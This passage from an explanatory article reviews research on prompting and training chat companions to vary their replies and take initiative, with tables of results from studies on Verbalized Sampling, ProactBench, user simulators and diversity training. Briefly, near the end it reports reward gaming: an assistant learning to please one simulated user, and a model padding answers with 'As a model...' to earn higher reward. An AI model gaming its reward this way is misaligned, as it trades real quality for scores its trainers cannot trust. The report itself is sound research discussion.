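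Zhang and colleagues tested Verbalized Sampling in conversation using a collection of dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another to give part of a small payment to the charity Save the Children. Nine models played the potential donor, using the real participants' personas, and GPT-4.1 played the persuader. In one version of the method, the model chose how many candidate replies to write, and the program picked one at random with equal chances. In the other, the model wrote five, and the program picked one according to the probabilities the model had stated.

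| Method | Gap from real donations | Share of distinct words | Difference in meaning within a dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 0.390 | 0.178 | 0.577 |
| Plain list of replies | 0.287 | 0.234 | 0.641 |
| Verbalized Sampling, equal chances | 0.198 | 0.269 | 0.664 |
| Verbalized Sampling, stated probabilities | 0.246 | 0.264 | 0.659 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.119 | 0.400 | 0.696 |
| People | – | 0.419 | 0.721 |

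*Averages over nine models for the four prompting methods, from Zhang and colleagues. The first column is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations, so lower is better.*

The last column matters most for Dana because it measures how much one speaker's replies vary within the same dialogue. Verbalized Sampling closed about 60 per cent of the gap between ordinary prompting and people. On distinct words, it closed only 38 per cent, while a small model trained on human replies closed 92 per cent.

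In the transcripts, one simulated donor with ordinary prompting agreed to give a dollar, then exchanged thanks and good wishes with the persuader for several turns. With Verbalized Sampling, another worried about groceries, offered ten cents, and then decided to keep the full two dollars. The method was much better at reproducing the range of donations than at predicting what a given person would do, since the average error for individual donors fell only from 0.649 to 0.625. A developer can therefore expect livelier characters in general, but little improvement in how closely each one matches its persona.

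Most of the gain may come from having the model write several replies, whether or not it gives them probabilities. A plain list produced more than half the improvement in both measures of variety. Picking among the replies with equal chances did slightly better than picking by the stated probabilities, though the two versions also differed in how many candidates the model wrote. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left Verbalized Sampling out of its main experiments because it did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8 per cent with the plain request and 77.6 per cent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

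The method also adds expense and delay because the model writes several replies for each one the user sees. Smaller models gained less variety and lost more quality in creative writing. The basic prompt doesn't prevent all five candidates from being questions. A developer could ask for a different conversational move in each candidate, but the donation study measured differences in meaning and didn't count moves.

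### Rules about variety, rates and occasions

A developer can also ask for variety directly. In OpenAI's guide for voice agents, the model that kept saying "Got it" stopped once its prompt included two more lines, "Do not repeat the same sentence twice" and "Vary your responses so it doesn't sound robotic." OpenAI says it has seen such a rule work when a system keeps repeating its sample phrases.

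This is a single demonstration by the company that sells the model, and it fixed a repeated phrase, not a repeated conversational move. Dana never repeats a sentence in her four replies about the swim, so she already follows the first line. The second might help her, but it doesn't specify what to vary, so a model could satisfy it by asking more imaginative questions.

A rate is more exact. OpenAI suggests telling the model not to reuse an opener "more than once every N turns", with an exemption for phrases required for legal reasons. The same form works for conversational moves, as in "ask a question in at most one of every three replies". Because the model's earlier replies are in its context, it can in principle check whether it is following such a rule. Zhan and colleagues used a related method, and found that listing the tactics already used lowered stickiness in both of their models.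 But GPT-4o broke a similar rule about reply lengths in the simulated interviews, so a developer should count how often the opener or move appears instead of assuming that the rule works.

A rate still leaves open which replies should contain the question. If Dana asks a question in three of ten replies, those could be the three where the user didn't want one. A rule that specifies when to do something avoids this by tying the behaviour to what the user has just said. OpenAI's guide does this for tools, with lines headed "Use when" and "Do NOT use when". For example, the agent may refund a customer after a confirmed outage of more than 240 minutes, but not if the outage is unconfirmed. The guide also divides a call into phases, each with a goal and a condition for moving on, so an instruction to collect an address stops applying once the agent has it.

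A model that follows rules like these, or Anthropic's newer rule about code comments, varies its responses because the material it responds to varies. If Dana may ask a question only when the user's message leaves something important unclear, she needs no separate rule about variety. But this rule is harder to apply than one that depends on how many minutes an outage lasted, because the model has to judge what is important.

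OpenAI's guide also shows how a program can replace the whole prompt when a phase ends. Replacing the prompt this way goes beyond using a fixed prompt, as do systems in which other model calls write new instructions at every turn.

### Planning an initiative and carrying it out

Initiative is harder to specify than variety, because the model has to decide what is worth raising and then raise it well. The 2023 study *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues*, the source of the notation p(r | D, C), tried to separate these steps within one prompt. Its method, proactive chain-of-thought, gives the model a list A of possible actions, such as "ask a clarifying question" or "answer directly". The model first writes an analysis t of the situation, then chooses an action a, and only then writes the reply r:

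p(t, a, r | D, C, A)

The researchers tested this on ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model of the time. With ordinary prompts, the models rarely asked for clarification, even when a question was ambiguous. The method helped a good deal with this and also made their changes of topic smoother. In bargaining, however, the models tended to give in to the other side, and writing out an analysis didn't fix their poor choice of strategy. Many current models reason before they reply without being asked, so they already do part of what this prompt was meant to achieve, but they can only choose well if they can tell which action suits the moment.

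*ProactiveEval* (Liu, Wan et al., 2025) tests the two halves separately. In target planning, the model has to infer a goal from a description of a situation. In dialogue guidance, it has to lead a simulated user towards a given goal. Of the 22 models tested, DeepSeek-R1 stood out at planning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at guidance. The distinction matters for prompting because a developer can supply a goal far more easily than a sense of timing. The abrupt utterances in the study of chats about users' favourite topics were failures of guidance, since those models had their goal from the start.

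### Initiative that nobody asked for

Neither study shows what a model does in an ordinary conversation where no one mentions initiative. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 198 simulated dialogues of up to ten turns. One model, the planner, decides which details the simulated user will reveal. At certain turns, called triggers, it also writes a rubric for good initiative before the assistant replies. The assistant sees only the conversation, and its reply is graded as a pass, partial credit or a fail.

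In one dialogue, a user who has spent several turns preparing an event installation signs off by mentioning plans to load the hatchback after work. One model wishes the user a safe drive. Another suggests loading the projector stand and extension cord last so that they come out first. Only the second reply shows initiative, because it uses what the user said to offer something new. Clarifying questions about facts the user has already given don't count as initiative, and neither do offers such as "let me know if you need anything."

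| Trigger | Intended turns | What the reply has to do | Pass rates of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 1–3 | Infer an unstated need from one detail | 20.4–72.9% |
| Critical | 4–7 | Combine several details into a new conclusion | 6.5–75.4% |
| Recovery | 8–10 | Add something useful, tied to an earlier detail, once the task is done | 1.0–37.2% |

*Lowest and highest pass rates, from Harfi and colleagues.*

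Recovery triggers are the closest to small talk, because the user has no open request and the model has to supply a reason to continue. GPT-5.5 did best on them, and 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20 per cent. Qwen3.5-397B passed 72.9 per cent of the emergent triggers but only 17.0 per cent of the recovery ones. In a sample of eight models, 44 per cent of recovery failures were generic closings and 45 per cent repeated work the model had already delivered.

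Recovery scores also correlated only weakly with six standard benchmarks, including IFEval. None of the correlations was statistically significant, although with 16 models a moderate one could easily be missed. A high instruction-following score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will take this kind of initiative unprompted.

The ranking of the models is less certain than the difficulty. GPT-5.4 was both the planner and the judge. GPT-5.5's lead over the second-best model shrank from 25.5 percentage points to 8.2 when a Claude model was the judge, and to 5.0 when Kimi K2.6 was. Recovery remained the hardest type under every judge.

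Harfi and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rubric for each recovery trigger as a system instruction and had it write the reply again. Human raters preferred the new reply to the model's ordinary one in 80 per cent of 144 comparisons, leaving out ties. They preferred it more than 70 per cent of the time even where the ordinary reply had already passed. The researchers conclude that the weakness comes from the model's default behaviour rather than a limit on what it can do.

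The model could therefore write the better reply without further training, but the rubric gave it much of what it needed. Another model had already identified this as a moment for initiative and had written a standard based on the details of that conversation. For the user with the hatchback, such a rubric might call for practical help with loading the car. A developer has to write Dana's system prompt before the conversation starts, so it can't mention the hatchback. The study shows that a model can act on good initiative once someone has described it, but not how often it could find the right detail from a general line such as "when the user has finished, offer one useful thought about something they mentioned".

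The Turing test results support this. With the minimal prompt, which gave only the goal of seeming human, the models mostly failed to work out what that required. They succeeded with the persona prompt, which described the behaviour. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says models can appear human-like but have "maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take". "Be proactive" also gives a goal without describing the behaviour, and in a companion that behaviour is even less defined than a packing tip. For example, someone who mentions a divorce may not want forward-looking help.

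### Rewriting "be proactive, be concise"

Suppose Dana's prompt now reads: "You are Dana, 31. You work in a garden centre. You are dry but kind. Be proactive. Be concise." A conditional version might be:

> You are Dana, 31. You work in a garden centre and you're dry but kind. Bring up your job only when the conversation touches on it.
>
> The user is here for company and hasn't asked for advice.
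>
> If the user mentions something that matters to them, good or bad, respond to that first and take as many sentences as you need. Otherwise, roughly match the length of their message.
>
> Ask a question only if you need the answer to understand them or they seem to want to say more. If either of your last two messages contained a question, don't ask one now. Say what you think, tell them something about yourself, or just accept what they said.
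>
> If a subject runs out, go back to something they mentioned earlier or start a new one. If they're leaving, let them go.

Nobody has tested this prompt, so all the effects described here are predictions.

The limit on Dana's job is meant to keep her from overplaying it. It should reduce mentions of compost, but the prompting fixes that Shin and colleagues tried for this problem had little effect.

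The sentence about company gives the reason for the other rules. It should help a model that can generalise from a purpose, but it may have little effect on a very literal one. It also rules out the advice older models gave by default in emotional support.

Two rules now replace "Be concise." The first, which takes priority, lifts the length limit when the user shares something that matters. The second has Dana match the length of the user's messages the rest of the time. This should keep Dana from answering news of the divorce with "Makes sense." It may also make Dana solemn about minor things, because the model has to judge what counts as "something that matters." Users who write long messages will also get long replies.

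The rule about questions sets when a question is welcome and limits how often the model can ask one, so that it doesn't find a reason to ask in every message. If the model follows the rule exactly, Dana never asks questions in two replies in a row, and at most a third of Dana's replies contain one. That is below the 42 per cent for the human supporters in Zhan and colleagues' data. Changing "either of your last two messages" to "your last message" would raise the limit to half. With either wording, a model that asks as often as the rule allows could fall into a regular pattern of questions and remarks.

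Suggesting alternatives to questions matters as much as limiting questions. A model told only to stop asking them might fall back on praise. Listing opinions, stories and simple acceptance as options should produce more kinds of reply. The prompt describes these options instead of giving sample sentences, so the model has no wording to copy. But when Dana talks about herself, the model will sometimes have to invent facts, and it may contradict them forty messages later.

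The last paragraph asks Dana to take the initiative only when a subject has run out, rather than in general. This should make her do so during lulls, as her developer wanted. Letting the user leave guards against the opposite fault, where Dana follows an instruction to keep the conversation going after the user has lost interest.

In the conversation about the swim, Dana could still open with "Where do you swim?" She would then have to answer the next two messages, the second of which is about the divorce, without asking a question. She might write, "That's a lot of cold mornings. I'm sorry it took a divorce to get you in there." The prompt only rules out the easy reply, so it doesn't ensure that a model would write anything that good.

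A developer can check most of this with little effort by running both prompts on the same users' messages, for at least forty replies each, and comparing the number of questions, the runs of the same move and the spread of reply lengths. Removing one rule at a time would show which rules matter. People would still have to judge whether Dana noticed what was important. The rewritten prompt is weakest here because it lists a few occasions in advance and relies on the model to recognise them. The recovery results suggest that models often miss a detail that a person would pick up, unless something outside the standing prompt points it out.

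## Several model calls, and training on human conversation

A developer who can't anticipate details like the hatchback or the divorce can have the program look for them during the conversation, using extra model calls to write a new instruction before each reply. Wei and colleagues propose this remedy. A developer with access to the model itself can also train it, either to talk more as people do or to keep more of the variety it had before post-training.

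### A fresh instruction for every reply

The Alibaba framework uses several prompted model calls to produce each reply. Two of them, the "awareness managers", do most of the planning. One infers from the conversation what the character thinks of the topic, how she feels, and whether she would rather explore the topic, switch to another or stop. The other estimates the user's mood, how satisfied they are with the topic and what else might interest them. The framework adds both outputs to the instructions for the calls that generate the reply.

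In the notation used earlier, a fixed prompt gives replies drawn from p(r | D, C). Here the distribution at turn t is

p(r | D_t, C_t)

where C_t is the conversation so far and D_t combines the persona with the notes for that turn. When the user says, "Most mornings, since the divorce really", one manager might note that the user has mentioned something painful, and the other that Dana is sympathetic and wants to stay with the subject. The next turn's notes might tell her to tell a story or let the subject drop. No standing request for initiative has to apply to both turns.

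Two further calls write the messages. A quick generator produces an immediate reaction, and an analytical one adds more considered messages in a loop. The program ends the loop partly by checking whether the messages cover what they should and partly at random. If the loop ended purely at random, with a one-half chance of stopping after each message, Dana would add one message in half of her turns, two in a quarter and three in an eighth. The length of her turns would then vary regardless of what the user had said. After the last message, the manager for Dana's own state runs again, so her mood carries over to the next turn.

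Wei and colleagues argue for separate calls because parallel calls can be faster than one long call, and because when a single call has several jobs, the result of one tends to interfere with the others. They make an exception for models with exceptional instruction-following, and recommend several calls mainly for models that aren't powerful enough to manage with one. This advice is in some tension with their claim that better instruction-following makes replies less dynamic, because it implies that better models have less need for separate calls.

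Better instruction-following should also help within the framework. Suppose a manager plans a question in 40 per cent of turns, and the generator asks one in 95 per cent of the turns where it is planned and 20 per cent of the others. Dana then asks a question in 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 50 per cent of her turns. A generator that followed every plan exactly would reduce this to 40 per cent. But if the manager planned a question in 80 per cent of turns, the same generator would ask one in 80 per cent, and the excess questions would come from the plan despite the extra model calls. This could easily happen, because the managers are also language models with fixed prompts.

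### What the Alibaba experiment measured

Wei and colleagues tested the framework with Qwen-max without fine-tuning. Six volunteers from their company had 20-minute conversations with the character. The researchers cut the conversations into 340 samples of 20 messages each and drew 30 random sets of five. Twelve other colleagues each read three sets and rated the character on eight statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

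The samples must overlap heavily unless each volunteer had many conversations. Without overlap, they would contain 6,800 messages, or 57 for every minute of six 20-minute conversations. If each sample instead started one message later than the previous one, about 450 messages would be enough, or a plausible four a minute. The abstract's figure of more than 3,000 rounds of conversation may count the same messages many times, because 340 samples of ten exchanges make 3,400. The raters were therefore probably judging a handful of conversations with six people.

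The raters liked the flow of conversation, the changes of topic, and the character's initiative and emotional awareness. One rater cited as a good response the character's withdrawal from a conversation after a user insulted it. Ratings of its language were mixed. Raters complained about overly structured sentences and a formal tone that didn't suit casual chat, as well as the repeated phrases and emojis. Making a new plan for each turn evidently didn't change the model's wording habits.

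Two statements in the questionnaire measure initiative. One covers whether the character showed intelligent initiative instead of the fault at issue, mechanically responding or querying. The other covers whether it expressed its interests, "such as by proactively asking questions", so a character that asked a question in every message could score well on it.

The bigger problem is that the paper doesn't support the comparison in its abstract, which says that volunteers also talked to the same character on a standalone model and that the framework significantly improved on it. The account of the experiment describes only conversations with the framework, and the discussion of the results gives no ratings for the standalone model. The researchers also didn't remove parts of the framework one at a time, so nobody can tell whether the managers, the memory or the random stop made a difference.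 The experiment shows that a small group of colleagues liked the character, but not that they would have liked it less with a single prompt.

Every module in the framework is an ordinary model following a prompt, so even a clear win would have shown only that several prompts with changing contents work better than one fixed prompt, not that prompting is inadequate. The framework also makes half a dozen or more model calls per turn, and some of them have to wait for others to finish.

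### Waiting for something worth saying

A later system, described in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), has better evidence behind it. The paper studies group chats, where a chatbot has to decide whether to speak at all. Earlier systems usually try to predict who will speak next. The researchers tested this approach on a collection of group chats in which 95 per cent of messages addressed everyone. GPT-4o predicted the next speaker correctly 69.7 per cent of the time when a message addressed one person, but only 12.1 per cent of the time when it addressed everyone, about the same as guessing.

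Their alternative gives the chatbot a stream of thoughts that the other participants don't see. When something triggers it, such as a new message, the system retrieves relevant memories, forms several possible thoughts, rates how strong the reasons are for saying each one, and decides whether to speak. The rating criteria come from a study in which 24 people took part in group chats and explained why they had spoken or held back. Their reasons included how relevant a thought was and whether it filled a gap in what the others knew.

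More than 82 per cent of the time, people preferred this system to one that predicted the next speaker and wrote replies from a fixed persona. It also scored higher on all seven measures, including coherence, initiative and how human it seemed. Part of the advantage may come from timing alone, because the other system had to guess when to speak in situations where such guesses are poor.

Timing matters less to Dana, who talks to one person and has to answer almost every message, but she could still benefit from forming a thought before deciding whether to use it. A program could give "Do you go there often?" a low score and choose the remark about the ferns. This resembles Verbalized Sampling, except that a score replaces the random draw. The score can depend on what the user just said, but a scorer that consistently favours questions would bring back the habit of asking them.

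Neither study compares several calls with one carefully written prompt on the same model. The most convincing uses of extra calls are narrower, such as Sato and colleagues' check for whether a user had already answered, because the researchers knew which fault the call was meant to correct.

### Learning from the human side of the conversation

All these systems still use a model that post-training has made into an assistant. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to play the user. They used 343,951 WildChat conversations to train a base version of Llama 3 8B to predict what the user wrote, given a one-sentence summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far. The model also learned to produce a special marker where the user had stopped replying.

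They compared it with assistants prompted to play users by revealing their request gradually, avoiding long messages and making occasional typing errors. They tried several versions of the prompts and kept the best, so this is a reasonably fair test of how far a persona prompt can take a model from its usual role.

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
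| Variety of words in opening messages | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words shared with the stated goal (lower is better) | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 0.0 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the original goal | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

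*Figures from Naous and colleagues, rounded. The third row is an F1 score .*

In the test for the fifth row, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and would like to hear the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, then offered an answer in about 61 per cent of cases, dropping the role of someone who needed help. Naous and colleagues call this "shallow instruction following", and it is the same failure as Dana slipping back into the assistant's role.

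The detector scores show that the prompts changed the models' style very little. Detectors of AI text mainly recognise the style of assistants, so a score near zero means that this style was still obvious despite the requests for short messages and typing errors. A high score is weaker evidence that a model writes like a person, because the detector may not have been trained on text from a model like UserLM.

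Another measure, perplexity, tests how well a model predicts what real users write. For N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | everything before it))

Like the branching factor, it can be read as a number of equally likely tokens. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, UserLM-8b scored 7.4 and the assistant version of Llama 3 8B scored 36.3.

The figure of 94.6 for varied wording, though, comes from comparing opening messages from different conversations, so it doesn't measure variety across turns. Training on human messages had removed the assistant's style, but UserLM still repeated itself within a conversation. In full conversations about programming and mathematics, so many of its messages began with "I", "You" or "Here" that the researchers blocked those words at the start of a message. They also discarded exact repeats of earlier messages, and any message longer than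 25 words or shorter than three. They blame the model's small size.

In those conversations, a GPT-4o assistant scored 57.4 per cent when UserLM played the user, compared with 74.6 per cent when another GPT-4o did. UserLM's conversations also differed much more from each other in wording and in how quickly the user revealed the request. Real users are probably harder to help than simulated ones, but some of the extra difficulty with UserLM may be artificial. It added demands that weren't in its goal, such as forbidding the standard functions for finding a minimum or maximum, far more often than GPT-4o did (43.8 per cent against 1.1).

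### Whether better assistants play people worse

Naous and colleagues' table gives mixed support for their conclusion that better assistants make worse user simulators. That conclusion would support the idea that a model loses flexibility elsewhere as it becomes a better assistant. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini at staying in role, keeping to its goal and ending conversations. It did better on the other three measures (varied wording, rephrasing its goal and, very slightly, the detector's score), although the text of the paper reports only two.

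The perplexity scores are also inconclusive. The assistant version of Llama 3 8B predicted users' messages worse than a 1-billion-parameter assistant from the later Llama 3.2 series. But on WildChat, the larger base model also did worse than the smaller one (48.1 against 29.1). Neither base model had assistant training, so something other than skill as an assistant must explain at least part of the difference.

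A cleaner comparison starts the same training from two versions of one model. When UserLM-8b started from the assistant version of Llama 3 8B instead of the base version, the detector's score fell from 80.2 to 56.5 and the variety of opening words from 94.6 to 89.0. The assistant's habits were still detectable after training on more than 300,000 human conversations. The version that started from the assistant was slightly better at staying in role (95.5 against 94.0) and keeping to its goal (97.8 against 94.7). Assistant training reduced variety and slightly improved instruction-following, which is the trade-off Wei and colleagues describe.

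Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested the conclusion more widely. They had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. For behaviour such as politeness or asking for clarification, they compared the simulator's rate M with the human rate H using

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, if people did something in 20 per cent of messages and a simulator did it in 40 per cent, the simulator would score 67. An overall index combined these scores with the task's outcome and the simulator's rating of the service.

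People who repeated the tasks scored 92.7 on the index, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM-8b scored 62.0, below prompted GPT-4o (71.2) and GPT-4o-mini (72.1). Even on communication style it did no better than GPT-4o (30.8 against 31.5), though its reactions to errors were closer to people's. UserLM was trained on people's requests to ChatGPT, with only a brief goal to follow, whereas the customers had detailed instructions. Its human manner probably didn't carry over to a different kind of conversation. A companion trained on chats with ChatGPT could have the same problem, because people who want code fixed don't talk as they would to a friend.

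Zhou and colleagues found that greater general ability doesn't reliably make a model a better simulator, except perhaps within the GPT series. This is a weaker and more believable claim than "better assistants make worse simulators". Most of the models were too cooperative and too uniform in style, whatever their general ability. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also finds a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing tasks. It tries to narrow the gap by combining pairs of simulators with complementary behavior.

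### Training an assistant against realistic users

A realistic simulated user can also help train an assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, changing only the simulated user. Some copies trained with a 14-billion-parameter assistant prompted to act as a user, and another trained with that same larger model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat. Judge models scored each conversation.

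The researchers then tested the assistants on 1,024 held-out conversations, using a checklist for each. They also recruited 283 people for writing tasks. Participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose one at each turn, for at least five turns.

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items met | Preferred by people to the starting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting assistant) | 51.1% | – |
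| Prompted | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Prompted, with a real opening message | 56.6% | not tested |
| Prompted, with a persona | 57.7% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on users' messages | 61.5% | 58.1% |

*Figures from Suh and colleagues. In the last column, 50 per cent would mean no preference.*

People saw no improvement in the assistant after it trained with the plain prompted user, but they preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. When they compared these two assistants directly, they chose the one trained with the fine-tuned user 57.3 per cent of the time. With personas such as "Be Impatient" added, training with the prompted user produced about 63 per cent of the fine-tuned user's gain on the checklists. Making the prompted user larger brought no significant further gain, but enlarging the fine-tuned user from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the share of checklist items met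 to 64.8 per cent.

The assistant trained with the plain prompted user seems to have learned to please that particular simulator. It scored 88.5 out of 100 with that user but only 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7 with the prompted user and 82.5 with the fine-tuned one. Cooperative partners could cause the same problem for Dana. If a simulated user happily answers every question, she has no reason to stop asking, whereas a user who loses interest and leaves would lower her score. Suh and colleagues didn't count questions, so this is a guess.

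The results are encouraging for a companion because the fine-tuned user's advantage over the plain prompted one was largest in creative writing (12.9 percentage points) and role-play (11.8). There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. One participant found the writing from the fine-tuned user's assistant "more personal and natural" and the other assistant's "generic and repetitive". The fine-tuned user's assistant tended to lose when people wanted something brief or in a strict format. But its checklist score for length and format didn't differ significantly from the starting assistant's, so the training didn't clearly make it worse at following such instructions.

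These results come from an assistant with 3 billion parameters, and the study measured how well people liked each reply. An assistant could win these comparisons and still make the same conversational move every time. MINT training targets this repetition more directly by rewarding a change of tactics between replies.

### Keeping the base model's variety

Other researchers try to prevent post-training from reducing a model's variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) first measures how this loss changes with model size. The researchers asked Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion for stories, and had a judge label features such as the setting and the main character's name. Larger base models told more varied stories, but larger assistants told less varied ones. Larger assistants usually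 follow instructions better, so this result is one of the closest matches to the pattern that Wei and colleagues predict. However, it concerns variety across answers, and the researchers attribute it to larger models fitting narrow training data more closely.

Their remedy separates what a text is about from how it is written. If z is a short description of a reply's content, they want the trained model to follow

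p(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

where R is the base model's distribution over descriptions and Q is the assistant's way of writing a reply that fits one. During pretraining, the model sees tags such as "location: Baghdad" before each passage and learns to predict them. During fine-tuning, the tags are still there, but the training ignores errors in predicting them, so it has little effect on how varied they are. In use, the model writes its own tags and then a reply to match.

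In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the variety of stories, measured as entropy, from 8.56 to 6.88. The new method kept it at 8.30, preventing about 85 per cent of the loss. Average scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning were almost the same, at 62.3 per cent with the tags and 62.4 per cent without. When the model skipped the tags and wrote its reply directly, variety dropped to 7.01, so it needs the tags every time to preserve most of the variety.

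For conversation, the tags could name a move such as "question", "story" or "accept". The model would then choose Dana's moves about as often as they occur in its pretraining text, and post-training would affect only how well she carried them out. Springer and colleagues suggest tagging whatever the developer wants to vary and the prompt leaves open, but they tested tags for content, not for moves. The method also takes a lot of computation, because another model has to tag the pretraining text, the new model has to be trained on the tagged text from the start, and every reply needs extra tokens. A developer can't add this to an existing commercial model. The largest model in the experiments was also very small by current standards.

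Reinforcement learning can add variety to a finished model. The method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives one model six numbered roles through system prompts such as "You are role 3", with no description of what the roles mean. All six answer the same request, and each answer earns a reward for quality plus a bonus for being different:

d_i = min over j ≠ i of (1 − e_i · e_j) / 2

Here e_i is a list of numbers representing the meaning of answer i, scaled so that two identical answers have a distance of 0. The formula uses the distance to the closest other answer, so if five roles answer "navy" and a sixth answers "teal", only the sixth gets a bonus. Answers below a quality threshold also get no bonus, so the model can't earn one with nonsense.

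On open-ended requests, the training more than tripled the average difference in meaning between Qwen3-8B's answers, from 0.132 to 0.482. Over 100 attempts, the trained model named 40 shades of blue, compared with 18 before. Its average score on seven general tests rose from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent, while its score on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, fell slightly from 78.4 to 76.9. The model took those tests without a role number, so the scores show that it kept its ordinary abilities but not whether its more varied answers followed instructions equally well.

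Prompting with numbered roles, without the training, increased variety much less. Given the same prompts, the trained model's answers were 77 per cent more varied than the original model's. Training with handwritten personas produced less variety than training with numbers alone, perhaps because a description limits how a role can develop.

The trained model's answers are more varied, but they can still resemble each other. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The trained model gave six different books, but three had titles beginning "The Night" and a fourth was *The Midnight Library*. Quality also fell on some tasks. With reasoning switched on, the model's score on one creative-writing benchmark dropped from 4.90 to 3.39. A different model learned to pad its answers with openings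 such as "As a model...", because long replies earned a higher reward.

A user who gets one answer without a role number sees none of the extra variety, because the model then behaves as usual. Dana's program could assign a different number at each turn, which might vary her moves but might also make her sound like six different people.

### Models that vary too much

More variety isn't always an improvement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety against a human target, using the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. If people give answer k with probability p_k and the model gives it with probability q_k, the collision ratio is

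R = Σ q_k² / Σ p_k²

A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied, or over-dispersed.

Suppose people respond to a certain message with a question 40 per cent of the time, an opinion 30 per cent, a story 15 per cent and simple acceptance 15 per cent. The chance that two people make the same move is 0.295. If a bot asks a question 80 per cent of the time, gives an opinion 10 per cent, tells a story 5 per cent and accepts the remark 5 per cent, the chance that two of its replies make the same move is 2.2 times the human figure. For a bot that chooses evenly among the four moves, the ratio is 0.85, because it tells stories and accepts remarks more often than people do.

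The researchers fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before training, three of them repeated themselves too much, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to the human level of 1. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 per cent of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could make repetition worse, as when the fourth model's ratio rose to 2.2 on one survey before recovering. On programming problems, two models started out too uniform and two too varied, and training on human solutions moved all four towards the human level.

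A short derivation explains why the error can go either way. If the model's probabilities differ from people's by b_k, so that q_k = p_k + b_k, then

Σ q_k² − Σ p_k² = Σ b_k² + 2 Σ p_k b_k

The first term on the right always makes the model more repetitive. The second is negative when the model gives too little probability to common human answers, and it can outweigh the first. The paper also proves that the difference on the left is never larger than the square root of KL(p ‖ q), the divergence of the model from people, so a model that imitates people closely enough must be about as varied as they are. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the two chances of a repeat can differ by at most 0.1.

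A bot can have a ratio of exactly 1 and still behave quite unlike the people in the example. This would happen if it accepted remarks 40 per cent of the time, told stories 30 per cent, and asked questions and gave opinions 15 per cent each. The experiments also used surveys and code, where each prompt gets one answer. To apply the method to conversation, a developer would need a model's weights and several thousand human replies of the right kind, and would have to condition each reply on the turns before it.

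The developer would also have to choose which people the model should imitate. If a thousand users asked Dana whether she likes cold water, a model that matched the general population would say yes to some and no to others, but Dana should give them all the same answer.
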